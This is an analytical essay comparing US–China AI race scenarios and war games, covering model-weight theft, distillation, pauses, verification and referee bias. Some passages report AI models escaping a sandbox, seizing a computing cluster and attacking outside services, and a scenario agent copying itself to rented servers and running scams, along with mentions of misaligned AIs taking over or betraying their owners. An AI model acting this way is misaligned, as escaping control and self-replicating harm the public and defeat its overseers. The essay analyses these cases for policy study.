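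*AI 2027* puts OpenBrain at SL2 in early 2026 and SL3 by the middle of the year, still well short of keeping out a determined state. Whether real companies have done better is hard to judge because there is still no agreed standard. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommended in 2026 that defence and intelligence agencies establish consensus guidelines for protecting weights and build a prototype in a government facility. This suggests that companies could not yet show they were safe from foreign spies.

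One incident suggests that OpenAI's security had serious weaknesses. In July 2026, according to IFP, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox, an isolated testing environment. They took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. An AI inside a company's network is a little like a disloyal employee, whom SL3 security should stop. If a person with the same access could have done the same thing, the cluster was below SL3. OpenAI may protect its most valuable weights better than this cluster, so the incident doesn't establish a security level for the whole company.

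Public evidence gives little reason to think that a lack of ability has kept China from stealing model weights. Chinese leaders may prefer to wait for a more valuable model, as they do in the scenario. They may also see less reason to risk a theft while their companies can learn so much from models that anyone can pay to use.

### What changes if the follower is a customer

A distilled model is weaker than the original, and the gap can be wider for some skills than for others. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, it was 95 days behind on Raschka's measure. But NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could turn a known software flaw into a working attack, and Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*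 (2026). One possible reason is that American models often refuse to answer questions about hacking, which leaves little to copy. The weakness may not have lasted, since Franzen says Kimi K3.1 Pro is particularly good at software security work.

A copy may also lack the original's safeguards. Just Security cites research suggesting that distillation can preserve dangerous abilities while weakening the limits on their use. If the copy's developer publishes its weights, anyone can download them, including terrorists.

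Distillation has quite different political effects from a theft. In *AI 2027*, Chinese operatives take Agent-2 in less than two hours, and the President responds with cyberattacks. Real distillation had gone on for about two years by late 2026, and no single day was much worse than the day before. Washington responded with a White House memo, a diplomatic cable, complaints in Chengdu and the September advisory, while the two presidents were still expected to meet in Shenzhen in November. Such gradual activity makes a sudden military crisis less likely, but it also means there may never be a clear moment when a government has to decide what it will tolerate. Critics of MAIM raised the same problem about automated research.

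Better security for weights would hardly help, because a company could reach SL5 and still sell its model's answers to a Chinese competitor that used a false name. To prevent that, the company would have to check customers' identities, watch for unusual patterns of questions, or release its best models later and to fewer people.

Late release could matter most during an intelligence explosion, because a company can't distil a model it has no access to. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 and Agent-3 to itself. If the best model on sale gave its users a progress multiplier of 1.5 and the leader's private model gave it a multiplier of 4, a follower with a perfect copy of the public model would still fall behind by another two and a half months of ordinary algorithmic progress every month. If the follower had stolen a private model with a multiplier of 3, it would fall behind by only one month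 of progress every month. A follower that depends on distillation can stay close for years and then quickly fall far behind, so the small gap of 2026 may be a poor guide to the gap at the most dangerous time. Chinese leaders who expected this would have a new reason to steal weights.

Distillation also affects how risky it would be for American companies to pause. Suppose Chinese companies are three months behind the best public models, and American companies stop for six months. If Chinese progress came entirely from distillation, Chinese companies would catch up in about three months and then have nothing new to copy. If it came entirely from their own work and continued at the same speed, they would be three months ahead when the pause ended. American officials use the claim that China depends on distillation to argue for tougher measures against Chinese companies, but the same claim also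 supports the view that the United States could pause without falling behind.

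## The works compared: which assumptions drive the conclusions

The conclusions of the main scenarios and exercises depend on a few assumptions about the rivalry, as does the answer to how risky an American pause would be.

| Work | Size of the lead | Effect of espionage | Trigger for escalation | Who can make an agreement | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Varies; several teams often finish at once | Wipes out leads late in the game | A rival is about to deploy transformative AI | Governments, if they start early | Build trust early and verify strictly |
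| *Situational Awareness* | Should be about two years; could be months or nothing if secrets leak | Hands China the weights or the methods | One side is about to gain a permanent advantage | The US government, on its own terms, once it is sure to win | Start a government project and win |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Small at first, but AI doing AI research could make it overwhelming | Lets each side see and sabotage the other's project | One country bids for sole control of superintelligence | Governments, under the threat of sabotage | Deter any such bid |
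| *AI 2027* | Six months, then two after the theft | Gives China a model that speeds up its research | The theft, then the fear of losing the race | Governments, but only AIs can check the treaties that last | Racing probably ends in an AI takeover |
| RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises | Uncertain; China leads in one scenario | Offers the United States a way to catch up in that scenario | Officials blame the wrong attacker, or think they have no time | The president and Beijing, though nobody plays Beijing | Prepare tests, plans and a back channel |
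| *AI 2040* | The United States has ten times China's compute before the deal | Helps expose hidden projects; companies publish their methods anyway | One side cheats, or the deal collapses | The two governments, then most others | Slow down together and verify it |

### Changing one assumption at a time

If nobody could steal model weights, Aschenbrenner would lose his most urgent argument for government control, although algorithmic secrets could still leak and he would still object to a chief executive commanding superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain would probably reach October with a longer lead, and the committee could slow down without considering military strikes on DeepCent, but Agent-4 would be just as misaligned. The case for sabotage as a deterrent would hardly change, unless the security that prevented theft also kept out spies and saboteurs. The deal in *AI 2040* would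 become slightly safer, because a covert project would have to train its own models.

A lead of two years instead of two months would change more. *AI 2027* estimated that superintelligence would take about a year once AI was doing the research. A country two years ahead could therefore pause for a year and still reach superintelligence before its rival's AI began doing the research. DeepCent's being only two months behind would no longer be an argument against pausing, and Aschenbrenner would have the margin for safety he wants. But Katzke and Futerman's warning about a pre-emptive attack would apply more strongly. China would also be keener on the deal in *AI 2040*, and the United States less so.

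If misalignment were easy to fix, the race ending of *AI 2027* would no longer lead to extinction, and MIRI's proposed halt would lose its main purpose. The American victory in the slowdown ending would not happen either, because it depends on a misaligned Chinese AI betraying Beijing. Aschenbrenner's argument would become more consistent, since the United States would need a lead only large enough to win, without extra time for safety. The plan in *AI 2040* would lose most of the advantage that Lifland thinks it has over an all-out race.

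The danger of war would remain even if alignment were solved. In Intelligence Rising, the weaker side attacked because it feared what the winner would do with its AI. Progress on alignment could even increase this fear, because an AI that reliably obeys its owner is a better weapon than one that might not. Hendrycks and colleagues' argument about accidents would no longer apply, but their argument about domination still would.

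China may not be racing to build superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". If he is right, the United States has much less reason to hurry, but an American pause could still let Chinese companies move ahead. China would also still have reason to fear an American superintelligence, and if it had no project of its own, sabotage might be its only way to respond. China would give up less by signing the deal in *AI 2040*, but it would also have less to gain from a guaranteed tie.

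American policy could make this assumption false. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may feel compelled to race if the American narrative takes hold. A crash programme that Washington was wrong to begin might therefore look justified a few years later.

*AI 2040* and MIRI's halt depend most on verification. If inspectors couldn't tell whether the other country had slowed down, each government would fear that it alone was keeping the agreement, and Aschenbrenner would be right to dismiss an early treaty. MAIM would also be weaker, because a government can't time an attack on a project it can't see. The back channel that RAND's players wanted would still work, since two governments can warn each other about an accident without inspecting anything.

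Verification can also partly fail. On the rough figures for *AI 2040*, a covert project would need about 11 years to reach dangerous AI with the number of chips the plan assumes, but only about three years with six times as many. If inspectors missed that many chips, the governments would still gain some time, though probably not enough for the plan to work.

Changing one assumption at a time misses some of the ways they interact. For example, preventing theft would lengthen the American lead, which might give China more reason to attack. Better security makes the United States safer only if the benefit of extra time for safety work outweighs the added risk of attack.

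### When spying is a threat and when it helps

Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* treat any theft that shortens the leader's lead as dangerous, because it leaves the leader less time to make its AI safe. Hendrycks and colleagues want each government to be able to stop the other, so they worry more about a project that nobody can see. In their work, spying can be a source of stability because it exposes such projects.

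The works also deal with different kinds of spying. Learning how far a rival has got can keep a government from panicking over a false rumour, while copying the rival's model weights gives it a new weapon. *AI 2040* tries to allow the first and prevent the second by opening research to outsiders while guarding the weights.

This separation is hardest to keep when governments depend on spies instead of inspectors. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a future in which AI improves quickly inside companies while the economy changes slowly. Outsiders would see little until a company released its new model. Satellite photographs would show the data centre but not what its AI could do, so a rival would need an employee or a hacker with inside access, who could probably steal something as well.

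Whether a country is ahead or behind also affects how it views theft. Most of these works assume that the United States is ahead, and they treat theft mainly as an American loss. In RAND's Cyber Surprise, where China leads, American players reportedly favoured acquiring or disrupting the Chinese model. Chinese strategists who think they are behind may likewise see espionage as a way to avoid a dangerous defeat.

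### Five futures that vary what the others hold fixed

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, presents five scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios differ in how fast AI improves and how many developers control the best systems. Comparing them with the works in the table makes it easier to see the assumptions behind those works.

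Most of those works assume that AI will keep improving quickly. In the Centre's Plateau scenario, companies run short of good training data, investment dries up, and progress has stalled by the end of 2026. Officials in both countries decide that AI won't give either side a decisive military advantage, and talk of an arms race fades. In reality, progress sped up in 2026. The scenario is still useful because it shows that much of the rivalry depends on what leaders expect AI to do, and that a few disappointing years could calm it without a treaty.

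The works in the table also tend to assume that governments will make the final decisions. In Big AI, however, China falls behind because it lacks chips, and a few American companies become so important to the economy that officials can hardly challenge them. The American lead over China does nothing to solve this problem, and the government might have made it worse if it had helped those companies win.

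In Diplomacy, the two countries reach an agreement after an accident. An AI agent called Nova copies itself to rented servers in late 2027 and makes about $140,000, mostly through scams, before anyone stops it. The damage is small, but the public is alarmed. In 2029 the American and Chinese leaders agree not to let their companies release more capable models. They don't ban development inside the companies, because neither trusts the other to stop and the tools to verify a ban aren't ready.

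That agreement has two possible outcomes. In one, researchers learn to detect when an AI is being deceptive, and dozens of countries later adopt a licensing system. In the other, safety research lags, partly because outside researchers can't study unreleased models. In 2031 an American company persuades the president to allow limited use of its research agents, and China follows within days. *AI 2040* avoids this problem because outsiders can experiment on the newest models, but it requires much better verification.

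The Arms Race scenario closely resembles *AI 2027*. China waits for American models to improve, then steals several in 2027 with an insider's help. It struggles to run them efficiently and keeps them out of its armed forces for fear that someone has tampered with the training data. The United States keeps the theft secret while it vets employees, prepares new export controls and probes Chinese networks. In the remaining scenario, Takeoff, AI rapidly improves itself.

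The similarity to *AI 2027* is weak evidence that such a theft is likely, because the two teams weren't independent. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the experts who advised the Centre for Future Generations. The Centre's team first assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict, but also added a second ending, a tense but lasting balance, after experts suggested it.

The Centre's method makes some of its choices unusually easy to see. Its team started with 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether America leads China by less than a year and whether anyone has a reliable way to align superhuman AI. These questions allow 512 combinations of answers. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest.

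One rule excluded any American–Chinese arms race in which AI could not automate AI research, which removed 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. The team thought governments wouldn't make AI such a high priority without the prospect of automated research, but leaders can race because they mistakenly believe it is possible. The team also left out futures with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse because it considered misuse more relevant to policy, though it did not think these futures unlikely. The number of endings that go badly therefore does not measure how likely a bad ending is.

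### How much players and referees decide

War games have a similar problem, because a referee has to decide what each move achieves. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, cites the war-game specialist Stephen Downes-Martin, who calls the referee "the dominant player". Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the facilitators of Intelligence Rising sometimes differed over how to handle an attempt to nationalise a company or judge whether a finished AI was safe.

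Epstein measured how much a referee's method can affect whether actions succeed, using 378 actions from nine games about an AI security incident. A script supplied the players' moves, and an AI referee set the number each action needed on a 20-sided die. Epstein then kept the rolls the same and had the AI judge the actions again. Between 3% and 6% of outcomes changed between success and failure when the AI could only adjust a number from the rulebook, compared with 14–16% when it could choose any number.

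Averages can hide these changes. A panel of four AI referees changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the total number of successes moved by only eight. In a long game, one changed outcome can affect everything that follows. Suppose, hypothetically, that an ending depends on five rulings, each with a 15% chance of being reversed if the referee judges it again. The chance that all five stay the same is 44%. If each ruling has a 5% chance of being reversed, the chance is 77%.

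Human referees may be more consistent or less consistent than these AIs, and Epstein measured only whether rulings changed, not whether they were right. The result is still a good reason to trust patterns that recur across many games of Intelligence Rising more than the story of any one game.

The goals that organisers give players can matter even more. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three AI models played opposing leaders in nuclear crises and used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the simulations. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) used a different game, in which two nuclear powers had a border dispute. The AI players avoided war when they chose their own goals, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

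League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their game also let players invent moves instead of choosing from a list, so they can't tell which difference from Payne's game mattered. But their result suggests a test for Intelligence Rising, whose organisers could run some games in which teams had to win and others in which they only had to protect their country, then compare how often teams attacked. The early free-form games, which had no formal winning conditions, are better evidence about racing than about war.

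The choice of players also affects the results. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) gave human experts and AI models the same fictional US–China crisis, set in 2026. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) reports that the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with the scenario. Officials and AI researchers might also respond differently from each other, but RAND has run too few sessions to measure any difference.

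League and Dawson say that human games, unlike real crises, have a strong bias towards action. A player who has set aside an afternoon to act as president will probably want to do something, and waiting for more information is dull. Games could therefore overstate the likelihood of both wars and treaties.

### When Americans play China

Most of the players in Intelligence Rising were Western, and many of them were much more comfortable playing Western governments and companies than Chinese ones. Gruetzemacher and colleagues aren't sure that the players who felt confident were also accurate. A player can portray a Chinese leader fluently while mostly repeating what Americans say about China.

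An exercise with an AI opponent had a related weakness. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes how, in November 2025, a team at George Mason University had an AI system play Russia against NATO defence attachés in an imagined Arctic crisis. The AI behaved coherently and put realistic pressure on the attachés, but the institute found that it was poor at representing leaders' psychology, strategic culture and friction between institutions. An American playing China would also find these hard to get right, and they could determine whether Beijing believed an offer or ignored a warning.

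Players could misjudge China's behavior in either direction. Those who distrust Beijing may play it as too aggressive. In Intelligence Rising, players worried about AI safety may have played it as too careful, which weakens the facilitators' case for accepting a Chinese victory.

One solution is to use more than one portrayal of China. *Human vs. Machine* randomly assigned players a China that wanted either to escalate or to preserve the status quo, and RAND could do the same in *Two Moonshots*. Advice that stayed the same against both versions would be more useful than advice that depended on a guess about Chinese leaders. If the advice changed, officials would know that they most needed to find out which version was more accurate.

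### Whether detail makes a story too convincing

A detailed scenario can seem more likely than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about the same break combined with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The combination had to be less likely, because the break could also happen without an invasion, but the second group gave higher estimates on average. The invasion supplied a reason for the break and made it easier to imagine.

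*AI 2027* could have the same effect. It names a power plant, gives the committee's vote and explains how the spies get in. Each detail may be reasonable, but each is also something the scenario could get wrong. Sarma and colleagues note the sceptics' objection that a series of plausible steps can be implausible as a whole.

But the conclusion usually doesn't need every step. If a story has eight independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening, the whole story has about a 17% chance. If its warning depends on only three of those steps, the warning has about a 51% chance of coming true, and other events could lead to the same result. For example, China could keep up through distillation instead of theft and still leave an American company with little time to pause. Critics who show that the whole of *AI 2027* is improbable have therefore not shown that its main warning is improbable.

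Researchers could test how detail affects readers by asking one group how likely an AI takeover is during a race with China, and asking a second group the same question after they read *AI 2027*. The second group might give a higher estimate because they learned something from the arguments, so a third group should read the arguments without the plot.

### What scenarios and games can do

Many scenario writers would say these objections miss the point. *Polyscene* (2026) explains that in scenario planning, a plausible future is one that can happen, and that planners don't rank scenarios by plausibility. They also check whether each scenario is consistent and relevant to a decision, and whether the set contains futures that really differ. The best-known success of scenario planning is that it helped the oil company Shell cope with the 1973 oil crisis better than its competitors.

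Games can also reveal questions that experts working alone would miss. Avin and colleagues wanted their role-play to identify critical decisions and gaps in research. RAND's players found that the government had no agreed way to test a company's claim to have built AGI. That finding is useful even if no company makes the claim in the way RAND imagined. An essay in War on the Rocks says much of a game's value lies in how players reach their decisions, which a count of wars and treaties does not record.

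Sarma and colleagues compare planning for AGI to planning for a war over Taiwan, which a government should do even if it thinks the war is unlikely. They recommend tying plans to observable signs, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research. They also want forecasters to estimate how particular decisions would change the odds. The *AI 2040* team provides a rare example by giving odds for each American strategy, though the same team proposed the plan.

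This is a good defence of using scenarios to prepare, but not of every use people make of them. *AI 2027* aimed for predictive accuracy, so readers can fairly judge its dates and probabilities. Expensive policies also need probabilities to justify them. A measure that would prevent a loss of 100 is worthwhile at a cost of 1 if the chance of that loss is above 1%, but at a cost of 40 only if the chance is above 40%. A back channel to Beijing costs so little that a plausible story is enough to justify it. A national AGI project could cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year and might provoke the attack it was supposed to prevent, so its supporters need to show that the danger is likely and that the project would reduce it.
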